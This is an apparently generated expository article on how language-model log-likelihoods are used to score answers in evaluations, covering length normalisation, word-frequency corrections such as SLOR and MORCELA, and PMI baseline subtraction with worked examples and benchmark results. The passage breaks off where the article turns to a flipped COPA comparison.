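# Likelihood scoring in automated evaluation: its biases and the contrastive corrections for them

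## How language models score text and what subtracting a baseline does

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most people use these models to write text, but the same probabilities can also be used to grade answers. In likelihood scoring, an evaluator gives the model a question and a candidate answer, then records how probable the model considers that answer. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, and developers rely on it to compare models during training.

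The probability a language model assigns to an answer is an imperfect measure of correctness because it also depends on the answer's length, how common its words are, and how many other wordings would have worked as well. The usual remedy is to score the same text again in a setting where its correctness should make no difference, and subtract that score from the original.

Choices of this kind can decide which model looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) used two plausible evaluation set-ups to score six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, so a developer picking training data would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the reversal can't be attributed to any single one.

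### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A short, common word is often one token, while a rare word is often split into several. Given a text $x$, the model outputs a conditional probability $P(t \mid x)$ of each token $t$ in the vocabulary coming next, and these probabilities sum to one.

An answer usually has more than one token. Its probability follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the question and the answer tokens before it:

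$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_m \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{m-1})$$

The rule is exact. Long products of numbers below one soon become too small to handle, so evaluators take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

A language model can score "the Pacific Ocean" as an answer to "Which ocean is the largest?" from the probability of each token. If each word is one token and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "Pacific" 0.8 after "the", and "Ocean" 0.9 after "the Pacific", the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Its log-likelihood is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more probable text. If two answers' scores differ by one, the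 higher-scoring answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

Likelihood scoring doesn't require the model to generate any text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluator joins the question and answer, drops the last token, runs the model once, and sums the log-probabilities of the answer tokens at their positions. A question with four options needs at most four runs.

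### Three ways to get a choice out of a model

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, uses a school science question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of each option separately and picks the option with the highest. Because the options never appear together, cloze scoring cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

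In letter scoring the prompt lists all four options beside the labels A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four labels. The organisers of *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, chose this form because the length of an answer then cannot bias its score. The price is that the model must have learned to connect a text with its label, and weak models have not. Biderman and colleagues ran both forms on the harder part of ARC, a collection of science questions where guessing earns about 25%. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with cloze scoring to 72.4% with letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing. (A hybrid form lists the options in the prompt but still scores their full texts.)

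*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves letter-format tests out of its main comparison because every one-billion-parameter model scored at chance on them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses cloze scoring for models of 200 million to three billion parameters. Qian and colleagues compared the two formats by whether scores rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Among models of two billion parameters, cloze scoring won 76% of its paired comparisons and letter scoring won 20%. Among three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, a shift they call suggestive because they tested so few models.

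With a prompted judge, by contrast, the evaluator asks a model in words for its opinion of a text that another model may have written. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses one prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and return a whole number from 0 to 100, and another that shows it two responses and requires an answer of A, B or a tie. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), collectors of preference data mostly use the paired form, while grading against a rubric calls for the single score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists dialogue, summarisation and code generation, which have no short list of options to rank, among the tasks where judges now stand in for human raters.

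Many commercial providers withhold log-probabilities, so their models can't be evaluated by cloze or letter scoring, but their written output can still be scored. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for models with public weights and has closed models write their answers. *Global PIQA* (2025) instead chooses the method by how a model was trained, using cloze scoring for base models and written answers for models tuned to follow instructions.

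### What else moves the score

A confound is a property of a text that changes its score without affecting the quality being evaluated. The simplest example is length. If the answer above is extended to "the Pacific Ocean by area" and each added token has a probability of 0.5, the log-likelihood drops from −1.02 to −2.41, though the answer is no worse. No token has a probability above one, so an extra token cannot raise the sum. Raw scoring therefore favours short options, as EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used evaluation program, points out.

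Word frequency affects the score even when sentences have the same length. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but the first will most likely score higher because "France" appears far more often in ordinary text.

Surface form competition occurs when different wordings of the same answer split its probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but a model will give far more probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "bathtub" 0.30, "a bathtub" 0.15, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle"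 0.02. Likelihood scoring then picks "puddle", although the model has put 0.46 on some kind of bath. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures surface form competition by taking the total probability of all wordings of each option, subtracting that of the listed wording, and summing the differences over the options. In this example, the whirlpool bath contributes 0.45.

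The effect persists in recent models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced only the correct answers in the easier part of ARC with their highest-scoring paraphrases, which raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model by about eight points. Some of that gain is mechanical, since the best of several wordings cannot score below the original. Better evidence comes from their two matched models, one trained on English text and the other on a Spanish translation of the same text. The English model led by 5.3 points when scored by raw log-likelihood, but the gap was 0.1 points when both models wrote out their answers. They also found sensitivity to wording in models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

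### Subtracting a baseline

An early use of baseline subtraction comes from chatbot research. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles and asked its name. The top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-likelihood of −0.91 per token, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". Because "I don't know" is a probable reply to almost any message, they subtracted a fraction of each reply's log-likelihood without a preceding message from its log-likelihood given the message.

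Every correction in this family has the same form:

$$\text{corrected score}(y) = s_1(y) - \lambda\, s_0(y)$$

Here $s_1$ is the text's score under the hypothesis of interest, for example that $y$ answers this question. The baseline $s_0$ is the same text's score under a counter-hypothesis, and $\lambda$ is a weight, usually between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full subtraction). The methods differ mainly in the counter-hypothesis. Removing the question gives the PMI score. Other methods replace the real input with a content-free one such as "N/A", or withhold the reasoning that led to an answer. The implicit reward is, up to a scaling factor, the text's log-likelihood under a fine-tuned model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model it was tuned from.

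Suppose two answers have these log-likelihoods:

| Answer | With the question | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| B | −5 | −5.5 | 0.5 |

Answer B has the higher raw likelihood, at 2.7 times that of A. Subtracting the baseline puts A ahead, because the question makes A about 55 times as probable, while B was already likely without the question and becomes only 1.6 times as probable.

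The choice also depends on the weight $\lambda$. A scores $-6 + 10\lambda$ and B scores $-5 + 5.5\lambda$, so A scores higher than B when $\lambda$ is above 0.22. Li and colleagues tuned the weight on held-out conversations. They warn that the subtracted term penalises fluent replies along with generic ones, and found that it could allow ungrammatical replies to be chosen.

### Quality plus bias

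Whether A deserves to win depends on what the four numbers in the table contain. Write each score as a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects bias:

$$s_1(y) = q_1(y) + b_1(y), \qquad s_0(y) = q_0(y) + b_0(y)$$

In the bath example, the probability of "whirlpool bath" is the probability of the concept, 0.46, times the share of that probability that falls on this wording, about 0.02. In logarithms, the total of −4.61 is −0.78 for the concept plus −3.83 for the wording. The puddle has no rival wordings, so it gets −3.91 for the concept and 0 for the wording. Its total is therefore higher, even though it scores lower on the concept, the part that reflects quality.

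With full subtraction, the corrected score becomes

$$s_1(y) - s_0(y) = q_1(y) - q_0(y) + \big[b_1(y) - b_0(y)\big]$$

This equals the wanted quantity $q_1(y)$ if the baseline contains no quality ($q_0 = 0$) and both scores carry the same bias ($b_1 = b_0$). Since only the ranking matters, it is enough for $q_0$ and the gap between $b_1$ and $b_0$ to be the same for every candidate. The derivation also assumes that quality and bias add on the scale in use.

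In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) stated similar conditions for a different problem, detecting DNA from bacteria that a model has never seen. The model's log-likelihood barely separated known from unknown bacteria because it largely tracked a sequence's proportion of the letters G and C. The researchers trained a second model on randomly mutated sequences, so that it would learn little beyond this background composition, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's.

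They assume only that the background model is less sharply tuned to the meaningful patterns, so the baseline can still contain some quality, which their final formula subtracts. Answers A and B show how much this matters. If the baselines are pure bias, A has a quality of 4 and B has a quality of 0.5. But suppose B is a sensible answer that the model rates highly even before it sees the question, and B's baseline of −5.5 consists of a bias of −9.5 and a quality of 4. B's score with the question, −5, then contains a quality of 4.5. This makes B the better answer, but subtraction still ranks it below A because the scores in the table are the same in both cases.

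Ren and colleagues' derivation explicitly assumes equal bias, meaning that both models capture the background equally well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists this as a requirement of the method, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that someone must first identify the background. If the question weakens the bias, full subtraction overcorrects. For example, if the bias with the question is one fifth of the baseline, A has a quality of −4 and B has a quality of −3.9, so B should win narrowly. Giving the baseline a weight of 0.2 would correct that case, but no single weight works if the bias shrinks by different amounts for different answers.

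Linguists can sometimes choose sentences to compare so that the bias is equal. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as the joint result of its message and its grammar. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because of the message alone. Comparing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical version of it holds the message roughly constant, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. Answers to a question have different messages almost by definition, so the baseline score has to correct for differences in how probable those messages are.

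Whether a bias is additive depends on the scale. Ren and colleagues assume that background and meaningful content arise independently, so their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. A judge's ratings need not be additive. Suppose a judge scores responses out of ten and gives long ones two extra points. A long response that merits nine can only receive ten. Subtracting the two points leaves it with eight, below a short response that merits 8.5.

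## The view that adjusting for length and word frequency is enough

Subtracting a baseline can remove information about quality along with bias, which is an argument for correcting as little as possible. On this view, an evaluator should adjust the model's log-likelihood only for length and word frequency, which are easy to count, because most of what remains in the score reflects the model's knowledge.

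Light adjustment takes little computation. As EleutherAI notes, dividing a score by the answer's length needs no further runs of the model, while scoring the answer again without its question needs an extra one. Rescoring also requires the evaluator to choose what replaces the question. Biderman and colleagues list an empty text, a special start-of-text token and a placeholder such as "Answer:" as options, and each can produce a different baseline.

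The more important argument is that a model trained on a great deal of text gives low probability to absurd statements, whatever question comes before them. Suppose a test asks what to do with a wet coat and offers "hang it up to dry" and "hang it up to drown". The second option is improbable even without the question, and that is part of the reason it is wrong. Subtracting a no-question baseline would discount this evidence, while dividing by length leaves it in the score.

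### Dividing by length

To offset the advantage that raw scoring gives short answers, length normalisation replaces the sum of log-probabilities with an average:

$$S_{\text{token}} = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{m} \qquad S_{\text{char}} = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{c} \qquad S_{\text{byte}} = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{b}$$

Here $m$, $c$ and $b$ are the numbers of tokens, characters and bytes in the answer $y$. In the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, so the character and byte scores are nearly the same for English text. An accented Latin letter takes two bytes, and most Chinese characters take three.

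EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness reports accuracy from raw log-likelihoods as "acc" and accuracy from byte-normalised ones as "acc_norm". It doesn't report token-normalised accuracy because its designers want scores that don't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give "Tuvalu" a log-likelihood of −6, but one splits the word into three tokens and the other keeps it as one. Their token-normalised scores are −2 and −6, although both models assign the word the same probability.

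Normalisation practice still varies. OpenAI used token normalisation for most of its GPT-3 tests in 2020, while *Global PIQA* uses byte normalisation for base models. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which describes a new model design, reports both raw and token-normalised accuracy on the easier part of ARC and treats neither as definitive when the options differ in length.

The choice of divisor can change which option scores highest. Suppose a model gives one option a log-likelihood of −6 over 3 tokens and another −9 over 6 tokens. Raw scoring picks the short option, which is about 20 times as probable. Dividing by tokens gives −2 and −1.5, so the long option wins. Now suppose the short option has 12 bytes and the long option has only 15, because the long option contains a rare word that the model splits into small pieces. Dividing by bytes gives −0.5 and −0.6, so the short option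 wins again.

Length-normalised scores also do not form a probability distribution, as *MARS* (2024), a paper on measuring model uncertainty, notes. For example, if a model has exactly four possible two-token answers that each have a probability of 0.25, every answer has a normalised score equivalent to 0.5, and the four add up to two. An evaluator can use raw scores to say that one answer is 20 times as probable as another, but cannot interpret a lead of 0.5 per token this way.

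Adjusting for length matters little when the options have similar lengths. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a collection of tests in Italian, found no significant difference between acc and acc_norm for prompts whose answers had comparable lengths. Benchmark designers can remove most of the length confound before scoring any model by choosing options of similar length. Where there were enough examples, *Global PIQA* dropped those whose two answers differed by more than 25 bytes, after adjusting for languages that need more bytes to say the same thing.

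### When division goes too far

Dividing by length works well if all the tokens in an answer have similar log-probabilities. But the first words often have the lowest, because they establish what the answer is about and make the rest easier to predict. In the earlier ocean example, "the" had a log-probability of −0.69, "Pacific" −0.22 and "Ocean" −0.11.

Adding a token with a log-probability above the answer's average raises that average. If an option scoring −6 over 3 tokens gains three predictable tokens at −0.1 each, its normalised score rises from −2 to −1.05, even if the added words are padding.

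A small model of the bias shows how raw scoring and division err in opposite directions. Suppose that equally good answers lose 4 points for settling on a topic, whatever their length, and another 0.5 for each token:

| Length in tokens | Raw score | Score divided by length | Raw score plus 0.5 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| 8 | −8 | −1 | −4 |

Raw scoring ranks the short answer higher, and dividing by length ranks the long one higher. Adding back 0.5 per token makes their scores equal. In this model, raw scoring is fair only if extra tokens don't lower the score, and division is fair only if there is no fixed penalty. But an evaluator has to find out how much a token normally lowers the score. For the options scoring −6 and −9, the long one should win only if that amount is above 1.

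This over-correction occurs in real benchmarks. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026, accepted at ICML) shows that length normalisation often replaces the bias towards short answers with one towards long answers. With or without normalisation, the size of the bias depends on how answer lengths are distributed in the benchmark, so neither scoring rule is a safe default for all benchmarks.

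Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, starts from an explicit prior over answer length, meaning the probability assigned to each length before the evaluator considers the particular answers. Combining this prior with the model's log-likelihoods gives each candidate a posterior, or updated probability, which the scoring rule uses. This removes linear length effects, in which each additional token changes the score by the same amount on average, as in the last column of the table.

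Bayesian accuracy needs no further runs of the model, so it keeps the main practical advantage of length normalisation. It consistently had less length bias than acc or its length-normalised counterpart across benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that dividing by length is a crude correction, but weaker evidence that the new rule identifies better models, since a rule that chose options at random would also have no length bias. The prior is also an assumption, though an explicit one that other researchers can dispute.

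*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models treat category labels of different lengths inconsistently even after standard length normalisation. Its method, which calibrates the whole label's score as well as normalising it, improved results by up to 10% on F1, a common measure of classification accuracy.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It divided each option's log-probability by its length raised to a power, either 1 for full normalisation or 0.1 for mild normalisation. Normalisation improved accuracy when the correct option was shorter and reduced it when the correct option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. This direction is odd, because dividing a negative score by length should help longer options. The result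 suggests that an overall accuracy figure can hide two large changes that cancel out.

### Subtracting word frequency

Length normalisation does not correct for rare words. The best evidence on their effect comes from linguistics, where researchers compare a model's scores with human judgments of acceptability, meaning how natural or well formed a sentence sounds. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a set of human ratings. "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" scored 1.19 standard deviations above the average sentence, and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" scored 1.11 below it.

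These ratings are useful here because people are thought to be largely indifferent to length and word frequency when they judge a sentence. If a model's scores depend heavily on either, that is probably a bias. Multiple-choice tests can't be used for this check because they show only which option is correct, not how good each one is.

The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

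$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \sum_{w \in s} \log P_u(w)}{|s|}$$

$P(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the sentence $s$, and $|s|$ is the sentence's length. $P_u(w)$ is the unigram probability of the word or token $w$, which is its share of all the words in a large collection of text. The sum is the log-likelihood the sentence would have if someone drew each word at random according to its frequency, regardless of context.

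So SLOR has a counter-hypothesis, even though its advocates can present it as a simple adjustment. This counter-hypothesis is fairly safe for judging grammar. Word counts contain no information about word order, so subtracting them removes little of what the researcher wants to measure.

The earlier sentences "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu" have six words each. Suppose their unigram log-likelihoods are −38 and −44, a gap of 6 because "Tuvalu" is much rarer. If the model's own scores are −20 and −26, the gap is the same, so the correction removes it and both sentences get a SLOR of 3.

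But a good model can use context. After "a citizen of", it gives country names a higher probability, so "Tuvalu" is less surprising than its overall frequency implies. If the model gives the sentence about Tuvalu −24, its scores for the two sentences differ by only 4. SLOR still corrects for the full difference of 6 in the unigram term, so the sentence about Tuvalu now gets 3.33 and the other gets 3. Weighting the unigram term by two thirds would make them equal again.

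In 2017, the linguists Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin compared several corrections and found that SLOR gave the best match with human ratings for two older kinds of model, namely those based on short word sequences and simple neural networks. *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) describes this line of work as well ahead of baseline models but generally well short of human performance. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), however, found that SLOR performed poorly with the paper's own models and added other ways of adjusting for frequency.

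Researchers also use SLOR to compare models trained on different text. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) altered training text to see how models learn an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Because the alterations also changed how often individual words appeared, the study counted words separately in each version, so that these differences alone could not explain why one model did better than another.

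### Fitting the corrections to human ratings

SLOR gives the word-frequency term full weight and assumes that division deals with length. Tjuatja and colleagues tested both assumptions by letting human ratings determine the size of each correction. Their method, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

$$\text{MORCELA}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \beta \sum_{w \in s} \log P_u(w) + \gamma}{|s|}$$

The weight $\beta$ controls the correction for word frequency. The constant $\gamma$ corrects for the side effects of dividing by length, and has the same effect as adding back the fixed penalty of 4 in the earlier table before dividing. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the formula is SLOR.

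The researchers used ratings of 1,450 sentences taken from a linguistics journal. The sentences came in pairs, one acceptable and one not, with equally plausible meanings. For each model, the researchers used linear regression to find the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predicted the ratings. They fitted the regression on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The models came from the Pythia and OPT families and ranged from 14 million to 30 billion parameters, which makes them small and old by current standards.

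Tjuatja and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with human ratings. The ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.86, which sets a practical ceiling. MORCELA had a higher correlation than SLOR for every model. The largest gains came with the two biggest Pythia models, where MORCELA's correlation was 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than the raw log-likelihood's. This closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the human ceiling, which implies correlations of about 0.33 for raw scores, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

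Most of the improvement came from the length parameter, $\gamma$. Adjusting it alone gave much of the gain over SLOR and matched the full method for the smallest Pythia models, while adjusting only $\beta$ gave little or no gain. The best $\gamma$ was positive for every model, between about 8 and 12 in the Pythia family. Dividing by length therefore favoured long sentences too much, the same error that Oostermeijer found in multiple-choice tests.

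Larger models needed less correction for word frequency. The best $\beta$ was below 1 for every model. Among the Pythia models, it fell from about 0.9 to about 0.65 as their scores matched human ratings more closely, which mostly happened with increasing model size. The best $\beta$ never came near zero, so even the largest models still needed a substantial correction.

The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at predicting rare words from context, as in the Tuvalu example. To test this, they ran the Pythia models on about 100 million tokens of text and measured how steeply a token's probability in context fell as its overall frequency fell. If context didn't help, both would fall at the same rate. The probability fell less steeply for models whose scores matched human ratings better, and these models also generally had a lower $\beta$.

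A $\beta$ below 1 could also arise because MORCELA fits its correction to human ratings. If people themselves prefer familiar words, the correction will leave some of the frequency effect in place. *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) links the acceptability of questions such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?" to how common their words and constructions are, so ratings of such sentences partly reflect frequency. This preference can't explain the trend with model size, however, because every model was compared with the same ratings.

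Whether word frequency is a confound also depends on what the scores are used for. Tjuatja and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, particularly rare words. Rare words slow readers down more than large models' probabilities predict. A researcher studying reading who corrected for frequency would remove a real influence on reading time.

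Larger models need less correction, so a fixed correction puts them at a disadvantage when models are ranked. In this experiment, the gap between SLOR and MORCELA widened as models grew, so SLOR understated how much the larger ones had improved. A fitted correction avoids this, but the evaluator needs human ratings and has to refit the correction for each model. For a question-answering test, the evaluator would have to set aside questions with known answers for fitting. The fitted values also may not transfer to other data. Tjuatja and colleagues tested only English and expect the exact values to change with more varied data.

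Even word frequency is hard to measure, because many developers don't release their training data. For the OPT models, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 texts generated by the largest OPT model they tested. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of sentences that sound fine but make no sense, used Wikipedia counts for GPT-2 and OPT. It also kept SLOR's original fixed weights and used the score as a single control for probability, word frequency and length.

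### Common phrases and rival wordings

If length and word frequency were the only important confounds, corrected scores would separate good sentences from bad ones even when the sentences were unrelated. Hu and colleagues tested this with two models. Average log-probability per token and SLOR did better than the other measures they tried, but the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences still overlapped heavily. The best measure ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time. The models scored about 80% on matched pairs, where the two sentences have nearly the same meaning. The difference is modest, but it fits the researchers' argument that much of the corrected score still reflects the probability of the message.

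Neither adjustment corrects for how common a whole phrase is. The chatbot reply "I don't know" is much more probable than the separate frequencies of its three words would suggest. SLOR subtracts only those separate frequencies, so the phrase still scores higher for being a stock reply.

Adjusting for length and word frequency also doesn't correct for competition from rival wordings. In the earlier bath example, competition from "bathtub" left "whirlpool bath" with a probability of 0.01, behind "puddle" at 0.02. If each word is one token, dividing the log-probability by length puts "whirlpool bath" ahead, at −2.30 against −3.91. But it raises the score of any two-word option in the same way. If the model gave "coffee cup" a probability of 0.012, that option would score −2.21 and win. Correcting for word frequency would raise the scores of both "whirlpool" and "puddle", because both words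 are rare.

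## The view that an answer's prior probability should be divided out

Holtzman and colleagues introduced the idea of surface form competition with the example of "whirlpool bath", which loses probability to "bathtub". An evaluator can't determine the size of this loss from the number of words in "whirlpool bath" or their rarity. Holtzman and colleagues proposed to measure it directly. The evaluator scores "whirlpool bath" a second time without the question, then divides the first probability by the second.

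In their geography example, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the test's author writes "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability, although the new wording doesn't change what GPT-3 has learned about population.

### The PMI score and Bayes' rule

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the PMI score is:

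$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

Dividing out the prior is baseline subtraction at full weight, with "no question" as the counter-hypothesis. A score of zero means the question did not change the answer's probability, and a score of 2.3 means it made the answer about ten times as probable.

In the earlier bath example, "whirlpool bath" had a probability of 0.01 given the question and "puddle" had 0.02. Suppose their probabilities without the question are 0.00004 and 0.0001. The question then makes "whirlpool bath" 250 times as probable and "puddle" 200 times as probable, so the right answer, "whirlpool bath", has a slightly higher PMI score (5.5 compared with 5.3).

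Bayes' rule gives the score a second meaning. The rule states that

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

and dividing both sides by $P(y)$ gives

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

Every option answers the same question, so $P(x)$ is the same for all of them and can't affect their order. Ranking answers by PMI is therefore the same as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. On this reading, the top-ranked answer is the one that best explains the question, regardless of how often people write it.

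The best argument for dividing out the prior is that $P(y)$ reflects how often a string appears in the model's training text, while a test's author chose the options for other reasons. Being common on the web doesn't make a phrase more likely to be the right option. Statisticians make the same kind of correction when the base rates in their training data differ from those in the data they apply the model to.

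### The domain premise

$P(y)$ is hard to estimate. Language models don't learn to assign sensible probabilities to fragments with nothing before them, and many test answers are extremely rare in web text. Holtzman and colleagues found that their estimates of $P(y)$ varied wildly. They replaced the empty context with a domain premise, a short text that sets up the right kind of answer without giving the question away:

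$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid d)$$

The domain premise $d$ is usually the last few words of the prompt. COPA, a test of cause and effect, includes the item "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Its domain premise is "because", so the baseline measures how common each option is as a reason for anything. For CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge that contains the bath question, the domain premise is "? the answer is:".

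The repair makes the derivation less exact. Bayes' rule still gives $P(x \mid y)$ if $P(y \mid d)$ is the answer's average probability over all questions in the domain, weighted by how common each question is, but a model's prediction after a bare "because" may not equal that average. Someone also has to write the premise for each new test.

OpenAI had already used a cruder version for GPT-3 in 2020. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, it divided each answer's probability given the question by the same answer's probability after only "Answer:" or "A:", because this improved accuracy on held-out questions. Holtzman and colleagues point out that OpenAI applied the method to only three of more than 20 datasets and published no comparison with its usual length normalisation.

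### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues made that comparison using four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 splits (parts of a dataset, such as the easier part of ARC) from 13 datasets. The prompts in the main experiment contained no worked examples. As a check, they also ranked the answers by the baseline alone, which doesn't use the question.

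These are some of the accuracies for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in per cent:

| Test | Random guessing | Baseline alone | Raw | Divided by tokens | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC, harder part | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC, easier part | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
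| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The gain is large on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 42.8% with PMI scoring, while a model 65 times its size got 33.2% with raw scoring. Across all the tests, PMI scoring won or tied on at least 62% of the splits for every model.

PMI's advantage was sometimes small compared with the variation across prompts. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the researchers tried 15 prompts. PMI had the highest average for every model, but for the largest one its lead was 74.8% to 72.5%, while the standard deviation across prompts was about 15 points.

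The baseline-only column helps to explain the pattern. On OpenBookQA, the baseline picks the right answer 10.6% of the time, less than half as often as guessing would. The right answers there tend to be less probable phrases than the wrong ones, so raw scoring is biased against them, and subtraction removes that bias. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a short passage, the baseline picks the right ending 43.5% of the time without the passage, so subtracting it discards useful evidence. COPA fits this explanation less well, since the baseline does slightly better than guessing there and PMI still helps.

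### Where subtraction did worse

PMI did not consistently do best on three datasets, and a different method did best on each. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to how the dataset was built. Its makers generated the wrong endings with GPT-2 and filtered them with another model, which left many endings that stay on topic but are strange in themselves. Choosing well therefore depends more on whether an ending makes sense internally than on how well it fits the passage. These absurd endings already have a low baseline probability, like the coat that one could "hang up to drown".

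On HellaSwag, PMI fell further behind raw scoring as model size increased. It scored 0.3 points lower for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points lower for the largest, while the accuracy of the baseline alone rose from 31.1% to 43.5%. This may be because larger models are better at recognising absurd sentences, so subtracting their baseline discards more useful information.

Raw scoring did best on the easier part of ARC. Simple programs that look up passages or count which words occur together can answer those questions. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing. Phrases that textbooks repeat have a high prior, which here favors the right answer.

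On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the baseline alone was often the best method. It scored either 62.2% or 37.8%, depending on the model, which are the scores a model gets by always giving the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the questions required more reasoning than GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, and correcting the scores can't fix that.

They also suggest why dividing by length works as well as it does. The usual method of building a token vocabulary produces tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer may roughly estimate how improbable the answer is in general. Length normalisation would then be a crude form of PMI. The two methods give different results on HellaSwag because a token count contains no information about whether an ending is absurd.

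### COPA Flipped

PMI's gains don't prove that surface form competition caused the low raw scores, because the baseline also reflects length, word frequency and everything else that makes a phrase likely. Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by reversing COPA's questions. In the flipped version, the two options become prompts, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each. Because the scored string is the same, different wordings of the answers no longer compete.

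In one example of this effect, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 in the original format and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second wording was roughly 55 times less probable, although it is just as good an explanation. In the flipped format, "the bar closed" had a log-likelihood of about −12 after either wording.

Raw scoring, length normalisation and PMI must all give the same accuracy on the flipped questions. The continuation is identical for both options, so the methods divide by the same length or subtract the same baseline. The informative comparison is between the flipped accuracy and the original ones:

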